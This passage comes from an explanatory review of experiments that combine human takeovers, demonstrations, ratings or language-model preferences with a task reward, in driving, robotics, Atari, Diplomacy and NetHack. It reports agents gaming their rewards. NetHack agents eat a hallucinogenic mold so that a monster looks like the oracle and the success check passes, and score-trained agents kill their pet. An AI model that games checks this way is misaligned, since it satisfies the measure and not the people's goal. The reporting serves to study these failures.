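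Adding the reward raised the average score in all seven games with the smaller number of corrections, and in five with the larger number. In the other two, Hero and Ms. Pac-Man, it lowered the score. The drop in Hero was smaller than the spread across runs, but in Ms. Pac-Man the average fell from 1,686 to 920. A reward can apparently interfere with fixed labels even when both reflect the same goal.

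Jiang and colleagues blame the labels' fixed bound, which can't adapt to rewards of different sizes. Their alternative is a *margin loss*, which looks only at differences between values:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_human)

Here m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.05 for every other action. The loss is zero once the value of the human's action exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.05. Adding the same number, such as 95, to every action's value in a state doesn't change the loss, so the corrections can set the order of the actions without fixing the overall level of their values, which the reward can set.

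One comparison method used the same reward and number of corrections as the version with fixed labels, but used the margin loss instead. It scored higher than the fixed-label version in all seven games with the larger number of corrections, and in six with the smaller. It scored 17,814 in Hero, compared with 7,729 for the fixed-label version, and 2,734 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 920.

That fits the scale explanation, but fixed labels also did poorly in these games when no reward was used, and a method that used only the margin loss beat them in every game. Fixed labels may be a poor choice when corrections are this sparse, whatever the scale of the reward. These experiments also measured success by the game's score, so they don't show whether a driving reward matches people's wishes.

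Jiang and colleagues also ran a small study with real people, who corrected 500 actions in a highway simulator. The instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. The only reward was −1 for a crash. An agent trained on both the corrections and the reward averaged 29.0 metres per second and crashed on 22% of drives. An agent that only copied the corrections averaged 27.9 metres per second and crashed on 41%. Adding the reward therefore improved both speed and safety, although it covered only crashes, the uncontroversial part of the goal.

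To separate the explanations in MetaDrive, researchers could keep the native reward at full size and replace the fixed labels with a margin. They would need to run each version several times, record the native return, and collect ratings from supervisors who didn't know which agent they were judging. If success recovered, the fixed labels would be the likely cause. If the native return rose while success or the ratings fell, the reward would conflict with what people wanted.

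Dividing the native reward by 100 would be easier and would bring its values into the range of the labels, but it would also reduce the reward's influence on the agent. A recovery would then fit either explanation, because a badly matched reward also does less harm when it has less influence.

### Robots that learn from takeovers and a success signal

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies learning from takeovers to physical robots. The clearest successes in combining takeovers with a reward come from robot arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system for tasks such as inserting a memory card or fitting a timing belt. An operator first provides about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which the researchers use to train a classifier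 that recognises when the task is done. The robot gets a positive reward only when it completes the task, and some tasks add a small penalty for gripper movements.

Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The operator then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. Her actions go into both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary one, and each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer. The values of her actions depend on whether they lead to success, and the actions get no separate label.

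| Task | Success, imitation only | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation only | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Cable clipping | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard assembly | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt assembly | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

The imitation agents had the same amount of human data, so this comparison resembles Peng and colleagues' test, but the result was the opposite. The reward also made the robots faster, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one. Imitation alone doesn't train an agent to work faster than its operator. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. One task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, used only demonstrations because live corrections weren't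 practical.

Several differences could explain why the reward helped here. The operator's examples define success, so the reward and the guidance have the same goal by design. The reward is 1 at the end, so the values stay between 0 and 1 apart from the gripper penalty, and no fixed labels compete with them. The reward also gives no points for partial progress, so a robot can't collect most of its points and then fail, as a car in MetaDrive can. These studies therefore show that people and a simple reward can work well together when they agree, but not what happens when they conflict.

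Even so, takeovers can distort a success reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the robot overestimate the value of its actions. Suppose the robot makes a mistake it could not have recovered from on its own, and the operator finishes the task 50 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the temporal-difference updates can give the mistake a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The HACO agent that drove toward the edge of the road was likewise credited for what a person did next.

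Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, address this problem directly. Their reward pays for success and charges a small cost c for each step. When a person takes over, the method goes back over as many as ten of the robot's preceding actions and lowers their values relative to a reference action learned from successful human behaviour. In simplified form, the loss for each of these actions is

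max(0, c + Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_reference))

The value of the robot's action must be lower than the reference by at least the penalty for one step. This puts the correction in the same units as the reward, and the loss is zero once the gap is that large. The operator can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the method then gives it the value of failing for the rest of the attempt. The robot can choose the highest-value action within a range close to what people do, with no penalty for departing from the demonstrations. On five tasks, the method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7% and 100%.

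Other successors use takeovers differently. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, so it can learn from people whose corrections are far from optimal. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two systems, ConRFT and HAPO, for fine-tuning large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. ConRFT combines imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO uses takeovers to steer the model away from unsatisfactory movements.

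*UniIntervene++* gives most of the supervisor's work to a second learning agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control. A person remains as a safety backstop. This saves human effort, but most takeovers then reflect what the second agent has learned, and only the human ones directly show what a person objects to.

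## Experiments that combine recorded demonstrations with the native reward

Recording people takes less human time than live supervision because nobody has to watch the agent train. But the agent can't learn from a recording how to recover from a mistake that the person never made. Researchers therefore often train the agent on a reward as well, and they combine the two in three main ways.

### Pretraining, imitation losses and distance penalties

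The simplest way to combine demonstrations with the reward is to train the agent to copy people and then switch to the reward, though after the switch nothing keeps the agent close to what people did. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games of the board game Diplomacy and then trained it further by having it play against itself. De la Cruz and Du (2017), in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that pretraining on even a small number of noisy games by non-experts shortened training considerably in three Atari games.

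Another way to combine demonstrations with reward is to keep an imitation loss during reward training. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. Their agent, DQfD, trained first on the recordings alone, then on a mixture of recordings and its own play. On recorded steps it minimised a margin loss, with a margin of 0.8, of the same kind that Jiang and colleagues used for corrections.

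The margin loss matters because recordings contain almost no information about actions the person didn't take. The network may give one of these actions a high value by chance, and temporal-difference updates then spread the error to earlier states. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss in two games, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

Over the first million steps, DQfD beat a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the demonstrator's best game in 14 of the 42, while pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in all 42. The experiments measured success by the game's score, so the demonstrations served only to help the agent learn.

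The training reward still had to reflect the points the demonstrator was playing for. Earlier agents had trained with every reward capped at 1, so in Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counted the same as one worth 10. Under that reward, the demonstrator would often seem to choose badly. DQfD instead trained on log(1 + reward), which makes the two actions worth about 10.1 and 2.4.

The third way is to train a policy to imitate the recordings and penalise the agent for departing from it, as in the KL-penalised objective for the car behind the lorry. This penalty applies wherever the agent goes, whereas an imitation loss applies only in recorded situations. In situations the recordings don't cover, the penalty helps only if the imitation policy still behaves sensibly.

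### Imitation with a safety reward

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested an imitation loss at Waymo, the self-driving car company, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's existing planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. All methods did best when trained on the hardest 10%, about 400,000 segments.

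The agent maximised its discounted reward plus a weight times the log-probability it gave to the recorded human actions. The reward was

R = min(d_vehicle − 1, 0) + clip(d_edge − 1, −2, 0)

where d_vehicle is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative once the car has left it. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. The reward can't be positive, so a car standing still with more than a metre of space on every side already earns the maximum. Only the recordings give it a reason to drive anywhere.

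The table shows the share of simulated drives in which the agent had a collision or left the road. Closed-loop imitation trains the agent in the simulator, so that the situations it gets into match those in the recordings.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, full test set | Route progress compared with the human driver, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
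| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest driving scenes, the agent trained on both demonstrations and reward failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 40% less often than the agent trained on reward alone. On the full test set, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined agent, though the difference is within the spread across runs. The combined agent also covered less of the route, which may explain some of its safety. In a separate test, the car drove considerably further with a small reward for progress, without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made performance worse.

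The agent trained only on the reward had more collisions and road departures than the agent trained on the reward and demonstrations together, although its reward penalised those events. The demonstrations must therefore have helped the second agent learn to avoid them, besides showing it how people drive. The reward-only agent also swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

Training on less data hurt plain imitation but barely affected the reward-only agent. With only the hardest 1% of segments, about 40,000, imitation's failure rate on the hardest test scenes rose from 5.8% to 7.7%, while the reward-only agent's went from 4.3% to 4.2%. Imitation needs many examples of a situation, but a distance penalty works the same way even in situations missing from the recordings.

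Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of the combined agent and 40 of the closed-loop imitator. Glancing contacts made up 16 of the imitator's failures and 8 of the combined agent's, and road departures made up 8 of the imitator's and 2 of the combined agent's. But 7 of the combined agent's failures came from entering another lane, while none of the imitator's did. The reward covers contact and the road edge but not lanes. In another 15 of the combined agent's failures, the car strayed from the recorded path and was then hit by a replayed vehicle. Real drivers might have braked, so the test probably overstates how often this kind of failure would happen.

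### Self-play driving with half an hour of human data

Cars can also learn by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control every vehicle. The cars may then avoid each other in ways that human drivers don't. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether a penalty for departing from human driving prevents this. They fitted an imitation policy to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, and a car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene.

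The results below come from 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Training | Reached goal among replayed human drivers | Collisions among replayed human drivers | Collisions among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play on the reward | 67% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 76% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

Driving like people and driving safely didn't conflict much here. On the training scenes, the penalty cut the average distance from the recorded human positions by about 60%, while the share of cars reaching their goals in self-play stayed at 93%. The penalty also almost halved collisions when the agent drove among replayed human drivers, compared with the agent trained without it, which had mainly learned to avoid copies of itself.

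In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with far more training. Their agents took 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers compared these agents with SMART, a leading imitation model, by placing each in 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic.

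| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play on the reward | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
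| Self-play with the human penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The penalty based on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled road departures. The combined rate of all collisions and road departures was 3.3% without the penalty and 3.4% with the 30-minute version. Only the larger datasets lowered it, to 2.8% and 2.5%. The collisions did become much milder, however. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% without the penalty to 2% with it.

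The penalty also slowed the cars, which took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 without it. They kept larger gaps and gave way at intersections. As in MetaDrive, discounting favours faster driving, but the effect here is small enough that a modest penalty can outweigh it. If these agents discount at γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53.

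Cornelisse and colleagues also scored how realistic the driving was. Half an hour of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, but more data didn't raise it further. SMART scored 0.755 but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the half-hour agent, so statistical similarity to human driving evidently doesn't guarantee safety.

The half-hour agent's advantage over imitation almost disappeared in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. It caused collisions in 2.6% of those drives, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for self-play on the reward alone. The other drivers were replayed and couldn't react to the car, so these figures don't measure driving among live people.

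Both driving studies measure the penalty as KL(π_human ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence in the lorry example. Suppose people use the hard shoulder once in a million times, and the agent uses it once in ten, reducing its other actions in equal proportion. The penalty is 1.06 with the lorry example's divergence, but only 0.11 with the one in the driving studies. The driving studies' version mostly penalises the agent for neglecting what people do and gives it more freedom to do things that people almost never do, so the safety reward has to rule out the dangerous ones.

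An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), used a large pretrained imitation model as the reference for self-play. Its policies drove more realistically than earlier self-play agents and were about 50 times smaller and 10 times faster than leading imitation models.

### Diplomacy against people

The Diplomacy experiments tested agents in games with human players. Seven players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe, and they need allies to do well. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions only through their moves. With seven players, an equal share of the score is 14.3%.

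Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play on the score alone | 13% ± 3 |
| BRBot | Score, against a policy imitating people | 23% ± 4 |
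| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | The same, with a higher minimum penalty | 27% ± 4 |

DORA's method had reached superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, but in games with people, DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. The two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third, though the margins of error are too wide to show that they were better than the best people or BRBot. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One noted that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do, and all three would have most liked to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents.

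DORA's reward was not misspecified, because the people were playing for the same score. Its problem was that it had learned by playing with copies of itself. BRBot had no penalty on its own moves, so its result suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how people respond.

Diplodocus also used the human penalty mainly to predict other players. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with a penalty weight of 0.0001. At that weight, the tilted-policy formula makes a move that raises the expected score by 0.1 percentage points about 22,000 times more likely relative to its human frequency. The factor is 1.01 at a weight of 0.1, the highest Diplodocus assumed for other players after the opening turn. Its training on human play still restricted it, because it chose from a shortlist of likely moves.

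In driving, the penalty helps a car fit in with other drivers, as it helps an agent fit in with other players in Diplomacy. It also leads the car to keep the following distances and unhurried pace that people may want for their own sake.

### Common habits and rare dangers

Demonstrations contain a lot of information about ordinary behaviour. Every second of recorded traffic shows how fast people drive, how much space they leave and who gives way. Dangerous situations are much rarer. Half an hour of recordings makes 200 nine-second scenes, of which only about two would be in the hardest 1%.

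Recordings also become less useful once the agent leaves the recorded path. *DriveMLP* (2026) bases a reward on the distance from an expert's recorded position and speed, but it ends a drive that strays too far because the replayed traffic no longer fits what the car is doing.

A simple safety reward can penalise every collision in simulation, including kinds that no recording contains, but it doesn't distinguish between the many driving styles that avoid collisions equally well. Combining the reward with human data works when the data still mostly determines which of those styles the agent learns. In Waymo's experiment the reward is zero except near a vehicle or the road edge, and in the two self-play studies it is zero until a drive ends.

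### When the combination fails

Poor demonstrations do lasting harm if the agent keeps imitating them. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because of either noise or bad driving. After reward training, the agents left the road in only 2–4% of cases, but this rate rose as the researchers increased the penalty weight. The 2026 agents' extra road departures may have a similar cause, since their imitation policies drove poorly. Poor demonstrations do less harm when they are used only for pretraining, because the later reward training can overwrite bad habits.

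A reward that favours behaviour unlike a human's at every step is harder to correct. MetaDrive's reward makes the fast drive on the 300-metre route worth 65 points more than the slow one at γ = 0.99. In the 2026 self-play experiment, the corresponding difference was about 0.16. Unless the algorithm rescales the reward, the penalty would have to be roughly 400 times as strong to restrain the car as much. A penalty that strong would suppress useful departures from human driving too, such as corrections of people's mistakes. The successes with sparse rewards are therefore weak evidence that demonstrations could correct MetaDrive's native reward.

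Hester and colleagues report that agents playing Atari's Road Runner usually learn an exploit that scores far more than people do and looks very different from human play. DQfD's demonstrations all came from people, and the best scored 20,200. Although DQfD kept its imitation loss, it beat that score and eventually matched the agent trained without demonstrations.

Human influence can also fade during training. None of these experiments gradually lowered a penalty weight, but pretraining without a later penalty is a close equivalent. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DNVI, an agent that started from human play and then trained on the score alone. It became steadily worse at predicting people's moves. Against a mixed group of programs, it averaged 15%, only slightly above DORA's 13% and well below the Diplodocus agents' 28% and 29%.

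Two newer systems try to prevent this. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) trains separate imitation and reward branches in parallel, so reward training doesn't replace what the imitation branch has learned. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) limits a racing agent's imitation error directly, so the designer can choose how closely the agent must follow a professional's style without tuning a weight to the scale of the reward.

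Whether the fading of human influence counts as a failure depends on how success is measured. Knox and Stone wanted it to fade because they took the written reward as correct. Even when success is measured by the written reward, human data can stay useful for a long time. In the hardest Atari games, DQfD used its recordings more often as training went on, because it kept reaching new parts of the game where they could help. If the goal includes matching how people drive, a fading penalty removes the only part of the objective that represents this.

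## Experiments that add learned ratings or preferences to the task reward

A model fitted to people's ratings or comparisons can score behaviour that no demonstration covers. The designer can either add that score to the reward, as in the combined objective, or use it to guide the agent's choices without changing the reward.

### Four ways to use a model of ratings

Knox and Stone compared these options in their TAMER+RL experiments. A person first trains an agent with ratings alone, which leaves behind a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's rating of action a in state s. A second agent then learns the same task from the native reward, using a standard algorithm called SARSA(λ), with Ĥ as an aid. For the 2010 tests on mountain car, Knox and Stone took two models from a group of 19 trainers, one of roughly average quality and the best of the 19. They tried eight ways of using each model.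 Four were largely successful, and the 2012 paper gave them names:

| Method | Change to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a), wherever the algorithm uses Q |
| Action biasing | The same sum, but only when the agent chooses an action |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual |

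The weight β stays constant in Q augmentation. In the 2010 tests of the other three methods, it shrank by 2% after every episode, leaving about 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes and almost none after 500.

Setting the starting Q-values to match the ratings helped only a little, and using the highest rating available in each state as a potential for shaping had hardly any effect. Knox and Stone suggest that ratings carry information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. One would expect this if people rate advantages. The best action then has an advantage of zero in every state, so a potential built from it is zero everywhere and adds no shaping reward.

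The ratings also helped much less when the agent started with high Q-values. The agent loses a point for every step in mountain car, so Q-values that start at zero are too high, and an action's Q-value falls when the agent tries it. If the ratings push the agent towards good actions, the Q-values of those actions fall first, and the other actions then look better. Knox and Stone got better results by starting the Q-values at about −120, so that trying a good action raised its Q-value.

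In 2012 they repeated the mountain car experiments and added cart pole, in which a cart earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright. They compared each method with an agent trained on the native reward alone and with one that only followed the ratings. They measured the reward collected over the whole run and the reward at its end.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing, control sharing | Beat both agents on both measures | Beat both agents on both measures |
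| Q augmentation | Beat the reward-only agent on both measures, and the ratings-only agent at the end | Beat both agents on both measures, but did significantly worse than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Same as Q augmentation | No significant difference from the reward alone |

These results use the best β the researchers found for each method. On cart pole, the ratings came from a single model trained by one of the two researchers.

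### Steering actions instead of changing values

Knox and Stone concluded that a method performs better the more directly it affects the choice of action and worse the more it alters the Q-value updates. Q augmentation does both, and its results fell in between.

For example, suppose that early in training the car behind the slow lorry estimates 70 for braking and only 60 for changing lanes, which is really worth 90. The model of the supervisor's ratings gives +1 to changing lanes and −1 to braking, and β is 10. With action biasing, the car compares 60 + 10 with 70 − 10 and changes lanes. It then receives the native reward for doing so, and its estimate rises towards 90. When β has shrunk to zero, the car still changes lanes because its own estimate is now right. If the supervisor had been wrong and changing lanes were worth only 50, the estimate would have fallen to 50 and the car would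 have gone back to braking.

Reward shaping makes the ratings part of the agent's value estimates. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a rating of +1 at every step can add up to 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points of human reward, which the agent controlling the car has to unlearn as β shrinks.

Action biasing still needs a weight, β, that suits the scale of the Q-values. In later experiments, Knox and Stone let β rise as high as 100 on mountain car and 200 on cart pole, with ratings mostly between −2 and 2. Control sharing doesn't need this scaling because its β is a probability. But it switches abruptly between two policies, which can make it hard for a trainer who is watching to give clear feedback.

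The advantage of both methods depends on the native reward being right. They help the agent find good behaviour sooner, but after that the native reward determines what the agent learns. Like potential-based shaping, they therefore give a supervisor no lasting way to correct a bad reward.

Knox and Stone also built a version in which a person can step in at any time while the agent is learning from the native reward. The weight then varies with the situation:

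β = c · (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

Here f describes the current situation as a list of features, and e records how recently the person gave feedback while each feature was active. The constant c is the maximum weight. β might be 0.9c in a situation where the person has just been training the agent, and 0.05c in one far from any recent feedback. Without further training, e decays everywhere and the agent comes to rely on the native reward.

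One of the researchers did the training. Both methods did better than the native reward alone, though three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance. The difference was least clear, relative to the spread across runs, for control sharing on cart pole with feedback that began after 25 episodes, but even there the agent earned almost twice as much reward as with the native reward alone. Agents earned the most over a whole run when feedback began in the first episode. Feedback that began after 20 or 25 episodes made good use of what the agent had already learned. Over the same number of episodes, it led to more reward than starting from scratch in three of four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth.

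### When ratings work as a reward

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) extended action biasing to deep neural networks. Its agent keeps separate networks for the native reward and the feedback, combines their outputs only when it chooses an action, and gradually reduces the weight of the feedback. The paper compared this agent with one that added the feedback to the reward. In a maze, a program playing the observer gave +1 for each step closer to the goal and −1 for any other step.

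Adding this feedback to the reward worked better than the native reward alone when the feedback was immediate. The benefit disappeared when the feedback was delayed by up to two steps, usually one. The feedback was close to potential-based shaping, with the negative distance to the goal as the potential, so it was nearly harmless when it arrived on time. *DQN-TAMER*'s own method handled the delay better. It also kept improving after the feedback stopped at episode 30, whereas an agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving.

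Reward shaping can also work with ratings from people. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks. Each watched an agent for ten minutes and rated it continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The system shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the environment's reward.

A person rated the agent for ten minutes, then a learned model of those ratings replaced the person for another ten. In one task, the agent had 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze, losing a point at every step and gaining 10 on reaching the treasure. In another, it had to catch a moving opponent. On these tasks, the ratings raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same algorithm trained on the native reward alone, and the agent reached that algorithm's level in half the time. In bowling, where the agent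 scores after every roll, the ratings made little difference.

The bowling result resembles the one on cart pole, where shaping also made no significant difference. In both tasks, an untrained agent soon learns from the native reward how well it is doing. In mountain car and the mazes, an agent that never reaches the goal loses the same number of points whatever it does, so the ratings can add more information. Human feedback in *GUIDE* also made the agents explore more of the maze early on, but the agents without feedback later explored as much.

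The 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and agent performance, but correlations can't exceed 1, so the figure can't show how strong the link was. Like Arakawa and colleagues, they define success by the environment's task. *GUIDE* never phases out the ratings, and 20 minutes of training is too short to show whether they would eventually pull the agent away from that task.

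### Comparisons with reasons attached

People may care about more than completing the task. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) added a learned human reward, with a fixed weight λ, to the native reward of a simulated off-road robot. They normalised both rewards first, which makes the weight easier to interpret. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In each of 350 questions, annotators compared two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, and ticked reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

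The robot succeeded on 67.5% ± 4.2 of its test drives with the native reward alone and 77.5% ± 5.7 with the human reward added at λ = 0.2. The paper reports testing in four scenes, with 30 drives for each method. But 67.5% of 30 isn't a whole number, and the averages and spreads match four groups of 30 drives. If so, the robot succeeded on 81 of 120 drives without the human reward and 93 of 120 with it. The 12-drive gap is encouraging but could be partly due to chance.

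Nayak and colleagues also varied how they trained the human reward model. In one variant, they penalized per-step rewards that were large or changed abruptly. The last two columns show how often annotators preferred the resulting robot in a blind test.

| Human reward model trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Preferred, λ = 0.1 | Preferred, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33% | 23% |
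| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68% | 82% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67% | 80% |

All four models learned from the same comparisons, but the plain version gave no better success than the native reward, so the gain depended on how the model turned people's answers into a reward for each step. A comparison constrains only the difference between two clips' total rewards. A model can therefore fit it by putting a large reward on a few odd moments, which the robot may then pursue, and the penalty makes this harder. The penalty worked about as well without people's reasons as with them, so the study gives only limited support for asking people to explain their choices. The spreads in these results suggest two groups of 30 drives, so the difference between 81.7% and 73.3% may be five drives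 out of 60.

In the blind test, three annotators chose between matched drives without knowing which policy had produced them. This is unusually direct evidence of people's preferences, but the paper doesn't clearly state which policy each variant was compared with. If the eight variants had been compared only with each other, equally often, their scores would average 50%. They average 61%, so the comparisons probably included another policy, most likely the one trained on the native reward alone. In that case, adding the plain human reward at λ = 0.2 barely changed the success rate but made the robot's driving much less popular, even though the reward came from human comparisons.

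Nayak and colleagues report how much room each combined policy left around obstacles, but not how much a policy trained on the native reward alone left. They show individual drives in which the combined policy kept a safer distance, but they chose these from successful drives. They also didn't train a robot on the human reward alone. The native reward already penalised collisions, driving close to obstacles and rough control, so it overlapped with the reasons people gave. This makes the study a mild test of what happens when the native and human rewards disagree.

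### A language model judges NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *MOTIF*, replaced the human judge with a language model. Their test was NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, fights monsters and collects items. On 10–20% of screens the game shows a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of these messages and asked which showed better progress. They used 500,000 pairs and fitted a reward model r_φ to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then received

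r_int(message) = r_φ(message) / N(message)³ if r_φ(message) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold discards the lower half of the messages. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. However often the agent triggers the same message, the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first payment, so it can't build up a large reward by going in circles. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by N, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with objects that its limited set of actions didn't let it use.

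The full reward is again a weighted sum:

r = α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_env

The first task was to maximise the game's score. Agents trained only on the language model's preferences scored higher than agents trained only on the score, and agents trained on both scored highest, in experiments with ten runs each. The combination worked best when the two rewards had about equal weight. Raising the weight on the score lowered the results until they were no better than those from training on the score alone.

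An agent trained only on preferences can outscore one trained on the score itself because the preferences reward steps that lead to points later. Opening a door earns no points, but the language model labels it as progress, which makes the game easier to learn, as people's labels did in Enduro. The score-trained agent headed down the dungeon as fast as it could and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The preference-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both used those fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the one trained on preferences alone.

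The preferences also depended partly on the score. The default prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximised the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Without that instruction, the agent did clearly worse, but still well. The messages came from agents trained on the score for a billion steps. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that this assumes a usable reward already exists, when such methods are supposed to solve the lack of one. However, the quality of those agents seems to have mattered little. When Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included a message from a game scoring above 700, performance dropped only slightly.

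The score rewards players for killing their own pet, which most players would not want to do. The player starts with the pet, and killing it earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to score from. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% ± 25.1 for agents trained on the preferences. The paper gives no figure for agents trained on both, so it doesn't show whether adding the score makes agents kill their pet more often.

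### Misalignment by composition

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The environment gives 50 points for standing next to the oracle and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded. The environment recorded success about 30% of the time for agents trained on both rewards, but the researchers watched them play and found that they almost never left the first level.

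The agents had learned to complete the task by hallucinating the oracle. An agent survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes other monsters appear to it as random characters. It then stays near a monster without attacking, although the monster may attack it. If the agent survives long enough, the monster eventually looks like the oracle. The environment checks only what the neighbouring character looks like, so it marks the task as complete.

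Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when combined. The oracle reward is so rare that an agent trained on it alone never starts learning. An agent trained on the preference reward alone learns to stay alive, fight and explore, but has no particular reason to stand beside something that looks like the oracle. With both, the agent has the skills to reach the loophole and a reward for using it.

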